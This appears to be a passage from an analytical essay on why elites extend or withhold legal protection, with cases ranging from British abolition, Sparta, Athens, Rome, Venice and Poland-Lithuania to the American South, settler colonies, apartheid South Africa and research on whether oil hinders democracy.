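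The movement drew its core support from Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They were concerned for enslaved people, and many also believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery. They saw the planters as part of the corrupt establishment that kept Dissenters out of universities and public offices.

Abolitionists also needed political power. In 1791 and 1792 they collected about 390,000 signatures, almost a fifth of the number of adult men, but the House of Lords blocked abolition. It passed in 1807 after a change of government, when conservatives could use it to appear responsive without giving up any power at home. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave many Dissenters the vote. They made up about 21 percent of the electorate and often held the balance between the main parties. Kaufmann and Pape think Britain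 would almost certainly not have paid such high costs without these favourable political conditions.

Moral conviction therefore depended on leverage, which British voters had and the people they wanted to free did not. Abolition differed in this way from most extensions of the vote, in which people gained rights because they were dangerous or useful. It is also very unusual, since Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of a country sacrificing so much for a moral cause abroad.

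Even British voters would pay only so much to oppose slavery. Duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846. Parliament then removed the duties, and British demand for slave-grown sugar helped raise the number of slaves exported from West Africa above 78,000 a year.

### Law that ordinary people will defend

In *The logic of commitment*, the legal scholar Paul Gowder argues that officials keep obeying the law only if enough people are ready to act together against those who break it. Each person will take this risk only if he expects others to join him, a problem Weingast has modelled as a coordination game. A court helps by announcing that an official has broken the law, so that everyone knows when to act.

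People also have to defend laws they dislike, because others will stop relying on people who defend only the laws they like. They will do so only if the legal system as a whole serves their interests. The system must therefore offer something to everyone whose help it needs, but it can exclude everyone else. In Athens, poor male citizens had equal legal rights, while women, slaves and resident foreigners did not.

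Gowder imagines a king whose nobles control his soldiers and so can make him obey laws that protect only nobles. If he then builds an army of his own, the nobles can no longer restrain him by themselves. They may gain the merchants' support by extending legal protection to them, but if the nobles fail, the king may become a dictator. A legal system that more people have reason to defend can survive more such shifts in power. Gowder therefore expects broader legal systems to outlast narrower ones, though this may take centuries.

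He adds that people care about respect as well as their material interests. They may turn against a legal system that treats them as inferiors even if it leaves them better off than disorder would. His example is the 1992 Los Angeles riots, which followed the acquittal of police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a black man.

Gowder does not claim to explain why elites first extended the law. He also accepts that law helps ordinary people keep power they already have but does not create it.

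### Gowder's simulation

Gowder explored these ideas with a computer simulation of 1,000 ordinary citizens and 100 elites. Each run begins with a random division of power and of "legal goods", the benefits people get from the law. In each round the elites can leave things as they are, take all the legal goods, or bribe some groups of citizens and take the rest. Citizens then decide whether to resist, and their chance of success equals the resisters' share of all power. Between rounds, power shifts at random from one group to another. A run ends when the elites win or after 1,000 rounds.

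Gowder ran the simulation 201,000 times, and 88.5 percent of the runs lasted all 1,000 rounds. Two results support his argument. Legal systems tended to fail sooner when some groups of citizens had much more power than others, probably because elites could cheaply buy off one strong group. They also failed sooner when the law treated some groups much better than others.

But legal systems also failed sooner when ordinary citizens had more legal goods on average, and the way elites make decisions in the model suggests why. Suppose the 100 elites hold half of the 10,000 units of legal goods, or 50 each, and expect a 54 percent chance of being overthrown if they take everything. Taking everything would give each of them 100 units with a 46 percent chance of keeping them. That has an expected value of 46, less than the 50 they already have, so they obey the law. If all 1,100 people had equal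 shares, each member of the elite would have only about 9 units, and taking everything would be attractive at the same odds. Elites therefore have more to gain by breaking the law when their shares are closer to everyone else's, even though equality among ordinary people makes those people harder to divide.

Power also mattered much more than law to how long legal systems lasted. Gowder's statistical models explained just over half of the variation, but only 4 percent without the measures of power. In some runs, groups that the law treated very badly lost power over time. Legal systems tended to last slightly longer when these groups lost power faster, which suggests that an unequal system can become more stable as its victims grow weaker.

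Gowder warns that only the direction of each effect is clearly meaningful, because its size may depend on how he built the model. He also assumes that elites always act together and that everyone considers only the current round. He could not fully explain why trust among citizens had such a weak and inconsistent effect, although trust is central to his argument.

### Where legal leverage came from

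Legal language seems to have had some influence of its own on people who took it seriously. Gowder, following Thompson, suggests that people who get used to giving reasons for using power may start to ask what justifies the laws themselves. Martin Luther King could attack racial segregation in the name of respect for law, and some white Americans who believed in the law may have found his argument hard to dismiss, though they still had to be willing to act on it.

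More often, law helped people use power that they or their allies already had. In *Slave Trade on Trial*, Martinez gives much of the credit for ending the slave trade to treaties and the courts that enforced them. Yet Kaufmann and Pape point out that international law also protected the traders, who could avoid British searches by sailing under another country's flag. Britain got the treaties it needed partly through bribes and threats. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to burn slave ships, and within months Brazil ratified a treaty it had signed in 1826.

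People who had no such power could lose their rights by legal means. English villagers sometimes went to court to defend their customary rights to graze animals or cut turf on common land. Over the eighteenth century, landowners used the law to extinguish many of these rights and enclose the land. Thompson found that villagers who could no longer fight in court still felt they had suffered a legal wrong.

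## Republics that kept law among citizens and excluded the rest

Several republics had laws that bound even their most powerful citizens, but most people there, unlike the villagers who lost their commons, could not even argue their case in court. Some of these arrangements lasted for centuries, so elites may be able to keep the rule of law among themselves without ever extending it to anyone else.

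### Sparta

At its height in the sixth century BC, Sparta had about 9,000 full citizens, called Spartiates. They and their families made up roughly 15 percent of a population of 250,000, according to *The Sparta Game* (Ober and Weingast 2016). About 65 percent were helots, slaves whom the citizens owned collectively and who had to hand over whatever they grew beyond what they needed to live. The rest were free non-citizens who lived in dependent towns and fought in Sparta's army.

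Weingast and Josiah Ober, a historian of ancient Greece, attribute the citizens' equality to the way Spartans fought. Heavy infantry stood in close formation, so one trained man was about as useful in battle as another. Since all citizens could cause about the same trouble, keeping the peace among them meant giving each about the same share.

Some Spartan citizens owned much more land than others, but Sparta compensated by making public consumption equal. Every citizen had to eat in a dining club and bring the same fixed amount of food, which could be no more than the poorest member could supply. A rich man could still race chariots, but he ate the same food as the poorest member of his club. Citizens watched each other for luxury, cowardice and leniency towards helots, and the authorities could demote anyone who failed in his duties.

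The helots had no protection. Every year Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on them. According to Plutarch, in the translation reprinted in *The Krypteia* (Adams, 2010), Aristotle said the declaration made it no impiety to kill a helot. Young warriors with daggers hid in the countryside by day and killed helots on the roads at night. Thucydides also reported that the Spartans once picked out more than 2,000 helots for their bravery, let them celebrate their freedom with wreaths, and then made them disappear. The declaration of war was a legal form that gave citizens permission to kill, whereas Thompson thought that rulers who use legal forms end up partly bound by them.

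Ober and Weingast think Sparta's large citizen body was itself the result of an extension. They suggest that a small group of rich Spartans feared losing control of Messenia, the region to the west, and offered land there to any free Spartan who would fight. They admit that the ancient sources say little about this. If they are right, the elite admitted thousands of poorer men because it needed soldiers, and gave them land taken from the Messenians, who also lost their freedom.

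Sparta's system was stable for about 180 years, but the number of citizens fell to around 1,300 by 371 BC. Estates became concentrated in a few families, and men who could no longer supply food to their clubs lost their citizenship. ACOUP's *This. Isn’t. Sparta, Part V* (2019) calls the fall "catastrophic and visible at the time", though it required a net loss of only about 1 percent a year.

Ober and Weingast argue that each expulsion made sense to the people who carried it out. Suppose a farm yields 100 a year, and each citizen, as a soldier, adds 500 a year to the city's security. Expelling one of 9,000 citizens reduces each of the others' share of that security by less than 0.06 a year, while the neighbour who takes over his farm gains 100. The rest of the club can also eat a little better once its poorest member has gone, and everyone involved has obeyed the law.

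This explains why the Spartans kept expelling people, but it explains less well why they did not recruit replacements, even though they had apparently done so before. Adding citizens may have been easier then because the Spartans had conquered land to give away. By the fourth century, new citizens would have needed land that existing citizens already held. The Spartans freed some helots who served in the army, but did not make them full citizens. In 371 BC an army led by Thebes defeated the Spartans at Leuctra, and Sparta soon lost Messenia and most of its helots.

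### Athens

Athens had about 30,000 citizens, all adult men, in a population of perhaps 250,000 in the later fourth century BC. These figures come from Carugati and Ober's *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)* (2024). Citizens and their families probably made up about half of the population, though women needed a male guardian to act for them in court. Most of the other residents were slaves or foreigners.

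The citizens relied on lotteries to keep each other in check. Each year 6,000 of them swore an oath as jurors, and a lottery assigned them to panels, usually of 201 to 501 members. The lottery and the size of the panels made jurors hard to bribe or frighten. Another lottery chose the council of 500 that set the assembly's agenda, and nobody could serve on it more than twice.

These rules restrained powerful individuals better than they restrained the assembly. In 406 BC the assembly had six generals executed after a single vote on all of them, despite objections that each was entitled to his own trial. Carugati and Ober think this lack of checks on the majority helped discredit the democracy, which oligarchs overthrew in 411 and 404. After democracy was restored the second time, the citizens declared an amnesty and made the assembly's decisions subject to written laws, which only a special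 jury-like body could change.

Courts usually accepted a slave's evidence only if it was given under torture that both sides had agreed to. In surviving speeches, litigants often challenge their opponents to hand over a slave for torture, apparently expecting them to refuse.

Yet the Athenian law on *hubris*, or deliberate humiliation, protected slaves and foreigners as well as citizens. Ober and Weingast (2013), in *Is Development Uniquely Modern?*, think its main purpose was to protect poor citizens, who did similar work to slaves and were hard to tell apart from them. If rich men got used to humiliating slaves, they might start humiliating poor citizens too. An anonymous critic of the democracy gave a similar explanation in the fifth century BC. But only a citizen could bring a charge of hubris, so a slave depended on a citizen being willing to prosecute.

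Foreign traders gained more reliable protection. In the mid-fourth century BC, Athens let them bring cases about overseas trade themselves, and told jurors to consider only whether someone had broken a written contract. Slaves who worked in banking could probably sue too. Ober and Weingast point out that Athens had lost its empire by then and could no longer live on tribute, so it needed taxes on trade, and traders could go to another port.

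The citizens were much less willing to share citizenship itself. In 451 BC they restricted it to people with two Athenian parents. In 403 the assembly voted to give it to everyone who had fought to restore the democracy, including foreigners and some slaves. The politician Archinus then had the decree overturned as illegal, using the same procedure that protected citizens from unlawful decrees.

Gowder thinks equality among citizens lasted because poor citizens were ready to defend it together. That equality ended when Macedon defeated Athens in 322 BC and imposed a property requirement that took political rights away from more than half of the citizens.

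### Rome

Roman citizens could appeal to the people against a magistrate who ordered them to be flogged or executed. Romans traditionally dated this right, called *provocatio*, to the founding of the Republic in 509 BC, though many historians trust only a later law of 300 BC. When Cicero prosecuted Verres, the governor of Sicily, in 70 BC, he described how Verres had flogged and crucified a man who kept saying that he was a Roman citizen. Cicero expected this to shock his audience because of the victim's status, since Romans routinely crucified slaves.

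Rome's Italian allies supplied at least half of its soldiers without having the legal protection that citizens had. In 91 BC, many of them revolted after the assassination of Marcus Livius Drusus, a politician who had proposed giving them citizenship. During the resulting Social War (from *socii*, Latin for "allies"), Rome offered citizenship first to communities that had stayed loyal and then more widely. The census counted about 394,000 adult male citizens in 115 BC and about 910,000 in 70 BC.

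Fear of revolt clearly drove this extension. But Rome's need for soldiers had given the allies the means to revolt, since they had fought in its wars for generations. Their new rights were more useful in court than in politics. They could vote only by travelling to Rome, and the Senate at first tried to confine them to a few voting groups where they would have little influence.

Law among the elite broke down soon afterwards. Soldiers increasingly depended on their generals for land and money, and in 82 BC the general Sulla captured Rome and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill without trial. Many were senators or other rich men. Within sixty years Augustus controlled the armies, and the Republic survived only in name.

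In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all free people in the Roman Empire. Probably no more than a third of them had been citizens before, and no one had revolted to demand it. The historian Cassius Dio, who disliked Caracalla, wrote that the emperor wanted more people to pay the taxes that only citizens owed.

By AD 212 citizenship offered much less protection. During the second century, Roman courts had begun to separate *honestiores*, such as senators, town councillors and army veterans, from *humiliores*, who included most other people. For the same crime, a town councillor might go into exile while a poor man went to the mines or was thrown to wild animals. Judges also began to allow the torture of poor citizens. That year's extension of citizenship may therefore have changed very little for a poor man accused of a crime, even if it looks like one of the largest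 extensions of law in history when measured by the number of citizens.

### Venice

In 1297 Venice limited membership of its Great Council, which chose most public officials, mainly to men whose families had recently sat in it. Historians call this the closing of the council, although the council grew at first and soon had more than 1,000 members. It closed over the next few decades, as membership became hereditary. In the sixteenth century the nobles and their families were about 4 or 5 percent of the city's inhabitants, and a much smaller share of all the people Venice ruled.

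Venice's nobles were afraid that one family would seize power, as families had done in Milan, Verona and many other Italian cities. They chose the doge, the head of state, through a long series of alternating lotteries and votes, so that no faction could control the result. The doge could not open letters from foreign governments alone. Most other offices lasted a year or so, and people often had to wait before holding the same one again. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to make himself a prince in 1355, the Council of Ten, which dealt with threats to the state, had him beheaded.

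Nobles also kept control of the army. Venice hired mercenary captains for its wars on land and sent noble commissioners to watch them. In 1432 it executed one of its most famous captains, the Count of Carmagnola, whom it suspected of treason.

Commoners had far more legal protection than helots. They could sue over contracts and debts, and public prosecutors could charge nobles who had committed crimes against them. A trading city had good reason to let people of any rank enforce their contracts. But nobles filled the main courts and made the laws, and in the fourteenth century they reserved some of the best business for themselves, including the right to run the state's merchant galleys.

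The nobles did sometimes admit new members. In 1381 they accepted 30 families who had helped in a war against Genoa. From 1646 they sold membership to over a hundred more, at about 100,000 ducats each, to pay for wars against the Ottomans. Neither expansion gave rights to commoners in general.

This system had lasted exactly 500 years when Napoleon's army threatened the city in 1797 and the Great Council voted to abolish itself. Not all nobles were equal in practice, since poor ones commonly sold their votes to rich ones, but no family ever managed to take over the state.

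### Poland-Lithuania

Polish nobles also protected themselves from their king. From 1430 the king could not imprison a landowning noble without a court's judgment, and in 1505 the king agreed to make no new laws without the consent of parliament, which the nobles dominated. Nobles made up roughly 6 to 10 percent of the population, an unusually large share for Europe. A noble with one small farm was legally equal to a magnate with hundreds of villages.

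While nobles were gaining these rights, serfs were losing theirs. Around 1518 the crown stopped hearing complaints from serfs on private estates against their lords. A law of 1520 required most peasants to work for their lord at least one day a week, and later generations often had to work several days. Until 1768, lords could sentence their serfs to death.

The two changes were closely connected, because the crown was the only authority that might have protected a serf from his lord, and noble liberty meant keeping the crown out of the lord's affairs. In England, by contrast, royal courts stayed strong enough to overrule a landowner, and over time began to protect some tenants who were not freeholders. Limiting a ruler's power can therefore leave people less protected if he was the only person restraining their local lord.

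From 1652 a single member of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had decided. This veto was meant to protect every noble's liberty, but magnates and foreign governments paid poor members to use it. Magnates also had private armies, so equality before the law gave small landowners little protection from them.

In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of Poland-Lithuania. The shock helped reformers pass a new constitution in 1791, which ended the veto and gave townspeople some of the nobles' protections, including security from arrest without a court's judgment. It promised peasants the protection of the law but did not free them. It also took the vote from landless nobles, because magnates controlled them. In 1794, during a rising against Russia, the general Tadeusz Kościuszko offered serfs personal freedom and lighter labour duties,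 partly to persuade them to fight. The rising failed, and the three neighbours divided what was left in 1795.

### The American South

In the American South, the law protected most people. The eleven states that joined the Confederacy had about 9 million people in 1860. Roughly 60 percent were white, and 3.5 million were slaves. White men had jury trials and written constitutions, and by then nearly all of them could vote.

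In the North Carolina case *State v. Mann* (1829), John Mann had hired a slave called Lydia for a year. She ran away while he was punishing her, and he shot and wounded her. A jury convicted him of battery, but Judge Thomas Ruffin of the state supreme court overturned the conviction. He wrote that "the power of the master must be absolute", because slavery could not work if slaves could appeal to the courts against their masters.

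Ruffin admitted that he found this principle harsh. He gave careful legal reasons in public for denying a woman any protection from the man who had shot her, so the habit of justifying power in general terms did not lead him to extend the law. The same court was less absolute in 1834, when it ruled that a slave who killed his overseer while in fear for his life was guilty of manslaughter, not murder. But this ruling left masters free to use violence short of killing.

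The Civil War ended slavery. Enslaved people helped by escaping to the Union army, and about 180,000 black men served in it. Three amendments to the Constitution then abolished slavery, promised everyone the equal protection of the laws and prohibited racial discrimination in voting.

White southerners took away many of black citizens' new rights once the federal government stopped enforcing them. Mississippi's constitution of 1890 required voters to pay a tax and to read a section of the constitution or interpret it to an official's satisfaction. Other southern states passed similar laws. In Louisiana the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Many poor white men lost the vote too.

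The Mississippi rules did not mention race, and in 1898 the US Supreme Court upheld them partly for that reason. They kept black people from voting because officials could decide whose answer was good enough. Losing the vote also weakened black people's legal protection, since Mississippi chose its jurors from qualified voters. Most black southerners could not vote again until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

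### How these arrangements ended

| Case | People inside the law | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta | About 15 percent, with families | About 180 years | Defeat by Thebes |
| Athens | About half, with families | 186 years, with two short breaks | Conquest by Macedon |
| Rome | A minority of free people until AD 212 | About 500 years from the law of 300 BC | Revolt by allies, then an emperor's decree |
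| Venice | Nobles were 4 to 5 percent of the city, but commoners could use the courts | 500 years | Conquest by France |
| Poland-Lithuania | 6 to 10 percent | About 365 years | Partition by three neighbours |
| American South | About 60 percent | About 200 years from the first slave laws of the 1660s | Civil war |

The dates are rough because the cases began and ended in different ways. For example, Sparta kept some helots long after it lost Messenia, and Rome's citizens lost control of their government more than two centuries before Caracalla's decree.

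Even so, law confined to a minority can last for centuries. The insiders in these cases never voluntarily gave everyone equal legal protection in peacetime. Athens came closest when it opened its commercial courts, but it did this for people who brought in revenue and could leave. Caracalla's decree was much broader, but it came from an emperor who was not bound by law, and it left slavery and unequal punishments in place.

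Foreign armies ended four of the six arrangements, and the Union army did much the same in the American South. The excluded had the most influence when they already had weapons and military experience, as Rome's allies did. Enslaved Americans had to wait for a war between white people before many of them could fight. In both cases, as under apartheid, a large part of the population had been useful to the elite for generations before it gained any protection.

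Conquest also did not necessarily help the people who had been excluded, or replace law among the elite with a more inclusive kind. The Messenians gained a state of their own, but Macedon reduced the number of Athenians with political rights, and most Polish peasants remained serfs under their new rulers.

These six cases probably make exclusive republics look more durable than they usually were. Historians know about Sparta and Venice partly because both lasted long enough to impress people and leave records. According to Ober and Weingast, the Greek world had about 1,000 city-states, and most left far less evidence than Athens. Aristotle, who knew about many governments that have since been forgotten, thought that restricting citizenship made oligarchies less stable than democracies. By the end of the fourth century BC, perhaps half the Greek city-states had adopted democratic institutions.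 In northern Italy, too, many republics gave way to rule by a single lord while Venice survived.

### What kept the insiders equal

Insiders did best at restraining each other when no member could build a private army. Spartan citizens fought side by side, Athenian voters elected their generals every year, and Venetian nobles watched their hired captains closely. In Rome and Poland, individual leaders gained their own soldiers. Roman citizens still had a right of appeal when Sulla published his proscription lists, and Polish nobles were still legally equal when magnates were buying their votes, but these rights no longer protected them well.

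Lotteries and short terms of office also helped, because a faction could not easily plan to capture an office that it might not get or could not keep. The Polish veto was much less successful. It let any member of parliament block the rest, so anyone who wanted to paralyse the state had to bribe only one member.

Equality among insiders sometimes depended on what they took from outsiders. Sparta could support thousands of equal citizens because helots fed them, and Polish nobles could agree on their liberties because those liberties included control over serfs. In such cases, an insider who wanted to extend the law to outsiders was asking his equals to give up part of what united them.

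### What this does to the doorstep theory

North and colleagues place three societies on the doorstep but not beyond it: Athens, republican Rome and the city-states of northern Italy. All three had an impersonal category, the citizen, that gave members of the elite shared rights. These cases do not contradict the theory, because the doorstep conditions only make it possible to extend such rights to everyone else.

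However, the cases suggest that the doorstep conditions explain less about extension than the theory needs. Venice is the hardest case. It had law among nobles, a state that outlived its rulers and civilian control of its forces, yet for centuries it did not open its council to commoners in general. North and colleagues could answer that Venetian nobles gained too much from keeping their privileges. That is plausible, but then the outcome depended on what the nobles stood to gain, and the conditions allowed either result.

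North and colleagues attribute Rome's lack of perpetually lived organizations to the emperor's power. But they also place the Republic, which had no emperor, on the doorstep. Either the Republic had such organizations and the emperors later destroyed them, or it was never fully on the doorstep. The collapse of civilian control over the army seems a better explanation of what went wrong.

Ober and Weingast disagree with the 2009 book's account of Athens, although Weingast helped to write the book. In their 2013 paper, they argue that Athens went past the doorstep and developed many features of an open access order, including commercial courts. They also point out that Athens gave foreign merchants land for their own temples. The assembly granted this land to particular groups, such as merchants from Cyprus. Ober and Weingast think these grants reflected a general policy, but the grants look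 more like the special privileges that Parliament later gave British companies.

Slavery is a more serious objection. By a common estimate, Athens had about 80,000 slaves, nearly a third of its population. Athens could count as an open access order only because the definition refers to what citizens can do and does not specify who must be a citizen. The same definition would make the American South of 1860 look fairly open, since white men there could form organizations and use the courts on roughly equal terms.

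The doorstep conditions are more useful for explaining whether elites can keep law among themselves. Rome and Poland both ran into trouble when individuals gained control of soldiers, as North and colleagues would expect, and Venice avoided this for five centuries. But the Venetian nobles who checked each other so well were under little pressure to share power with anyone else.

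## What happened to people whose work the powerful did not need

Most of the outsiders in those republics worked for the insiders. Spartans could terrorize the helots, but if they had driven them all away, the Spartans would have had to farm the land themselves. Such cases can't show what happens to a *dispensable majority*, a population whose work, taxes and military service the powerful no longer need.

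History has no exact example, but the closest are probably settler colonies, where newcomers wanted the land but not the people living on it, and oil states, whose governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much. South Africa under apartheid is a useful contrast because its white minority depended on black workers.

### Settlers who wanted land

The historian Patrick Wolfe argues in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006) that settlers got rid of native peoples mainly to gain access to territory, whatever they said about race or religion. They could do this by killing people, moving them or absorbing them into settler society.

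Wolfe compares American Indians with enslaved black people. A slave's child added to the owner's wealth, while an Indian's child was one more person with a claim to land that settlers wanted. He thinks this is why Americans classed anyone with an African ancestor as black but considered a person with a white ancestor less Indian. Slave owners had a reason to keep black people alive and close by, though not to give them rights, while settlers had no such reason to want Indians nearby.

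Indians had some leverage while European powers were competing for North America. Spain, Britain, France and others wanted allies, and Wolfe links the treaties they made with Indian nations to this competition. In Australia, where Britain had no serious rival, it recognized no Aboriginal right to land. European powers made treaties to win allies much as elite factions extended the vote to win supporters, and what Indians gained this way was no more secure. By the 1820s no European power remained in the American south-east to compete for an alliance with the Cherokee.

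### The Cherokee

The Cherokee held land in Georgia and three neighbouring states. Many were successful farmers, and some owned plantations and slaves. In 1827 they adopted a constitution much like that of the United States, which denied the vote to men of African descent. If elites tend to extend legal protection to people who live as they do, the Cherokee should have been good candidates for it.

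Wolfe finds that their success made Georgia's officials more hostile. Farms and a written constitution were signs that the Cherokee meant to stay.

Georgia used its own laws against the Cherokee. One act, which BlackPast's *(1831) Worcester v. Georgia* (2007) reprints, banned them from assembling any council to make laws after 1 February 1831. Another, quoted in the judgment in *Worcester v. Georgia*, required white people living among the Cherokee to get a licence and swear an oath, or face at least four years' hard labour. The second act also let the governor raise a guard for the mines, because prospectors had found gold on Cherokee land. Georgia's courts would not let Cherokee testify against most white people.

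Samuel Worcester, a missionary from Vermont, refused to get a licence and went to prison. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled for him, holding that the Cherokee were a nation with sovereign powers and that Georgia's laws did not apply on their land. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Worcester v. Georgia* explains that the decision later became the foundation of tribal sovereignty but did not prevent the removal of the Cherokee. President Andrew Jackson wanted them gone, and Georgia was already giving their land to its citizens by lottery.

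In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a removal treaty that their elected government rejected. The US Senate ratified it by one vote. Soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee in 1838 and sent them west of the Mississippi. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of the 16,000 died in the camps before departure or on the journey, which is known as the Trail of Tears.

The ruling failed much as Gowder would expect, because too few people were ready to act on it. Many white Americans objected to removal, and the act that authorized it had passed the House of Representatives in 1830 by only 102 votes to 97. But the objectors lost, and the voters who lived closest to the Cherokee were getting the land.

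Indians could sometimes stay if they gave up their nation. A treaty allowed Choctaw to remain in Mississippi as citizens with individual plots of land, and thousands chose to. Congress applied a similar policy much more widely in the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided tribal land into plots that the owners could eventually sell. Tribal land had let Indians live independently. Wolfe reports that their landholdings fell by two-thirds, from about 155 million acres to 52 million, in the half-century after 1881. Congress made all Indians citizens in 1924, which gave them the same legal status as their neighbours.

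These cases are an imperfect guide to what elites would do to their own citizens. The Cherokee wanted to keep their own government and were not asking for Georgia's protection, so removing them did not take away rights they had held under Georgia's law. They also owned something valuable, whereas elites might ignore people who were no use to them but did not stand in their way.

### Tasmania and the cattle stations

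British settlers arrived in Tasmania in 1803 and wanted land for sheep and farms, as the National Museum of Australia's *1830 A human hunt* explains. Convicts supplied most of their labour, so the settlers had little use for Aboriginal workers.

British officials regarded Aboriginal people as subjects of the Crown, which in theory gave them the law's protection. As fighting over land grew worse, Lieutenant-Governor George Arthur took that protection away by declaring martial law in the settled districts in 1828 and labelling Aboriginal people "open enemies". At about the same time, he issued picture boards showing a white man and an Aboriginal man each hanging for killing the other's people. According to the National Museum of Australia's *The Black Line*, the equality shown on the boards did not exist, because courts seldom punished white people properly for crimes that sent Aboriginal people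 to the gallows.

In October 1830, Arthur sent soldiers, police, settlers and convicts across the island in a long human chain to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The chain had about 2,200 people, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Black Line*, but they caught only two. By then violence and disease had killed most of the Aboriginal population. The government later moved about 200 survivors to an island in Bass Strait, where only 47 were left in 1847.

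The Tasmanian case is harder to dismiss as settlers fighting foreigners, because Arthur suspended the law for people his own government counted as subjects. However, they were at war with the colony, and by 1830 the colonists greatly outnumbered them.

A later Australian case shows what happened when employers stopped needing people who were already citizens. For decades, cattle stations in the north had relied on Aboriginal stockmen and paid them very little. In 1966 a federal tribunal ruled that they should receive the same wages as white stockmen from the end of 1968. Many owners then sent the workers and their families away. Helicopters and better fences were already reducing the need for stockmen, so the ruling was probably not the only cause.

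These families lost their livelihoods, and often their homes on ancestral land, but they kept their legal status. In 1976 Parliament passed an act that returned large areas of the Northern Territory to Aboriginal ownership. Legal protection can therefore outlast the need for people's work. But Aboriginal people were a small minority with the support of many other voters whose work the country still needed, and a majority whose work was no longer needed would have fewer such allies.

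### South Africa

South Africa's white minority had also taken most of the land, but its mines, farms and factories depended on black labour. The government tried to keep the labour without accepting the people as citizens. It assigned black South Africans to "homelands" and treated them as visitors everywhere else. A government circular of 1967 said that Africans who were no longer fit for work, or superfluous in the labour market, were expected to return to their homelands. This group included old people, widows and women with young children.

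In January 1973 workers at a brick factory in Durban went on strike for better pay, and tens of thousands at other firms soon joined them. Strikes by black workers were almost always illegal, but employers could not easily replace so many people at once, and many granted small pay rises.

In 1979 the Wiehahn Commission, which the South African government had appointed to review labour law, recommended letting black workers join registered unions. The government changed the law that year, partly because it thought registered unions would be easier to control, but they proved harder to control. Workers used their new rights to organize, and by the mid-1980s the unions had hundreds of thousands of members and were working with protest movements in the black townships.

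Drawing on economic statistics and interviews with both sides, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood (2000) argues in *Forging Democracy from Below* that this pressure changed what the economic elite stood to gain from apartheid. White elites had feared that democracy would raise their taxes and also end the state control of workers' movements on which their privileges depended. Years of strikes and unrest reduced the value of those privileges. In *An Insurgent Path to Democracy*, Wood adds that business leaders then pressed the government to compromise.

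For example, suppose a company earns 100 a year under apartheid and would earn 70 under democracy, because wages and taxes would be higher. It has a financial reason to support apartheid until unrest costs it more than 30 a year. Protesters can therefore end its support without being able to overthrow the government, which black South Africans were never close to doing by force. But if the company replaced its workers with machines, strikes would cost it nothing, and the protesters would have to find some other way to hurt it.

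There are other explanations for the end of apartheid. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew South Africa's short-term loans, and the next year the US Congress imposed sanctions. When communist governments collapsed in 1989, the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, lost much of its foreign support. The collapse also made the ANC less frightening to white voters. President F. W. de Klerk legalized the ANC in February 1990, three months after the Berlin Wall fell.

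The end of the Cold War explains the timing well, but business leaders began changing their minds earlier. In September 1985 the chairman of Anglo American, the country's largest mining company, led a group of businessmen to Zambia to meet the exiled leaders of the ANC. The financial pressure is hard to separate from Wood's explanation, because the banks were reacting partly to unrest in the townships.

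The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo put more weight on the elite's own choices. According to a review of their book in the Daily Maverick, they describe South Africa's transition as driven by elites, and argue that old elites often accept free elections in return for rules that protect their interests. Their account and Wood's could both be true. Unrest may have pushed the elite to negotiate, and the elite's wealth and control of the army may have helped it get good terms.

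Wood's other case, El Salvador, complicates the role of labour. Peasants there supported a guerrilla army. The war made large estates less profitable, and more of the elite's income came from commerce, which did not depend on forced farm labour. This reduced need for coerced labour may have made democracy easier for elites to accept. But the guerrillas could still fight, so the elite also had a strong reason to settle with them.

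### Does oil prevent democracy?

Writers on AI often use oil states as a model, because an oil industry can support a government while employing very few people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) tested whether relying on oil exports makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. After allowing for influences such as income and Islam, Ross found that countries that relied more on oil exports were more authoritarian. The same was true of countries that exported other minerals, but not of those that exported farm products. Farming employs more people for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to private producers.

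Ross considered several reasons for this. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends money. It can also buy support with jobs and subsidies, or pay for a larger security force. And oil can make a country rich without the education and new kinds of work that often encourage democracy. Ross also quoted a sceptic, John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

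Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil might not be responsible. A country with a weak government and little industry might depend on oil and also be a dictatorship, even if oil had no effect on its politics. They therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed less democratic when they had more resource wealth. Another 19 seemed more democratic, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.

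Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only for the period before about 1980. Foreign companies had kept most of the profits from oil until governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate they cite, nationalization raised governments' share from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

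Andersen and Ross also point out that comparing oil states only with their own past is misleading. These countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more, so oil may still have left them less democratic than they would otherwise have been.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100 if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They also admit they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

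Other researchers doubt that the pattern is general. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil producers such as Mexico and Indonesia became democracies. They argue that any harmful effect is mostly limited to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and may reflect those countries' unusual history. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on democracy or on civil liberties, which are closer to legal protection than democracy is.

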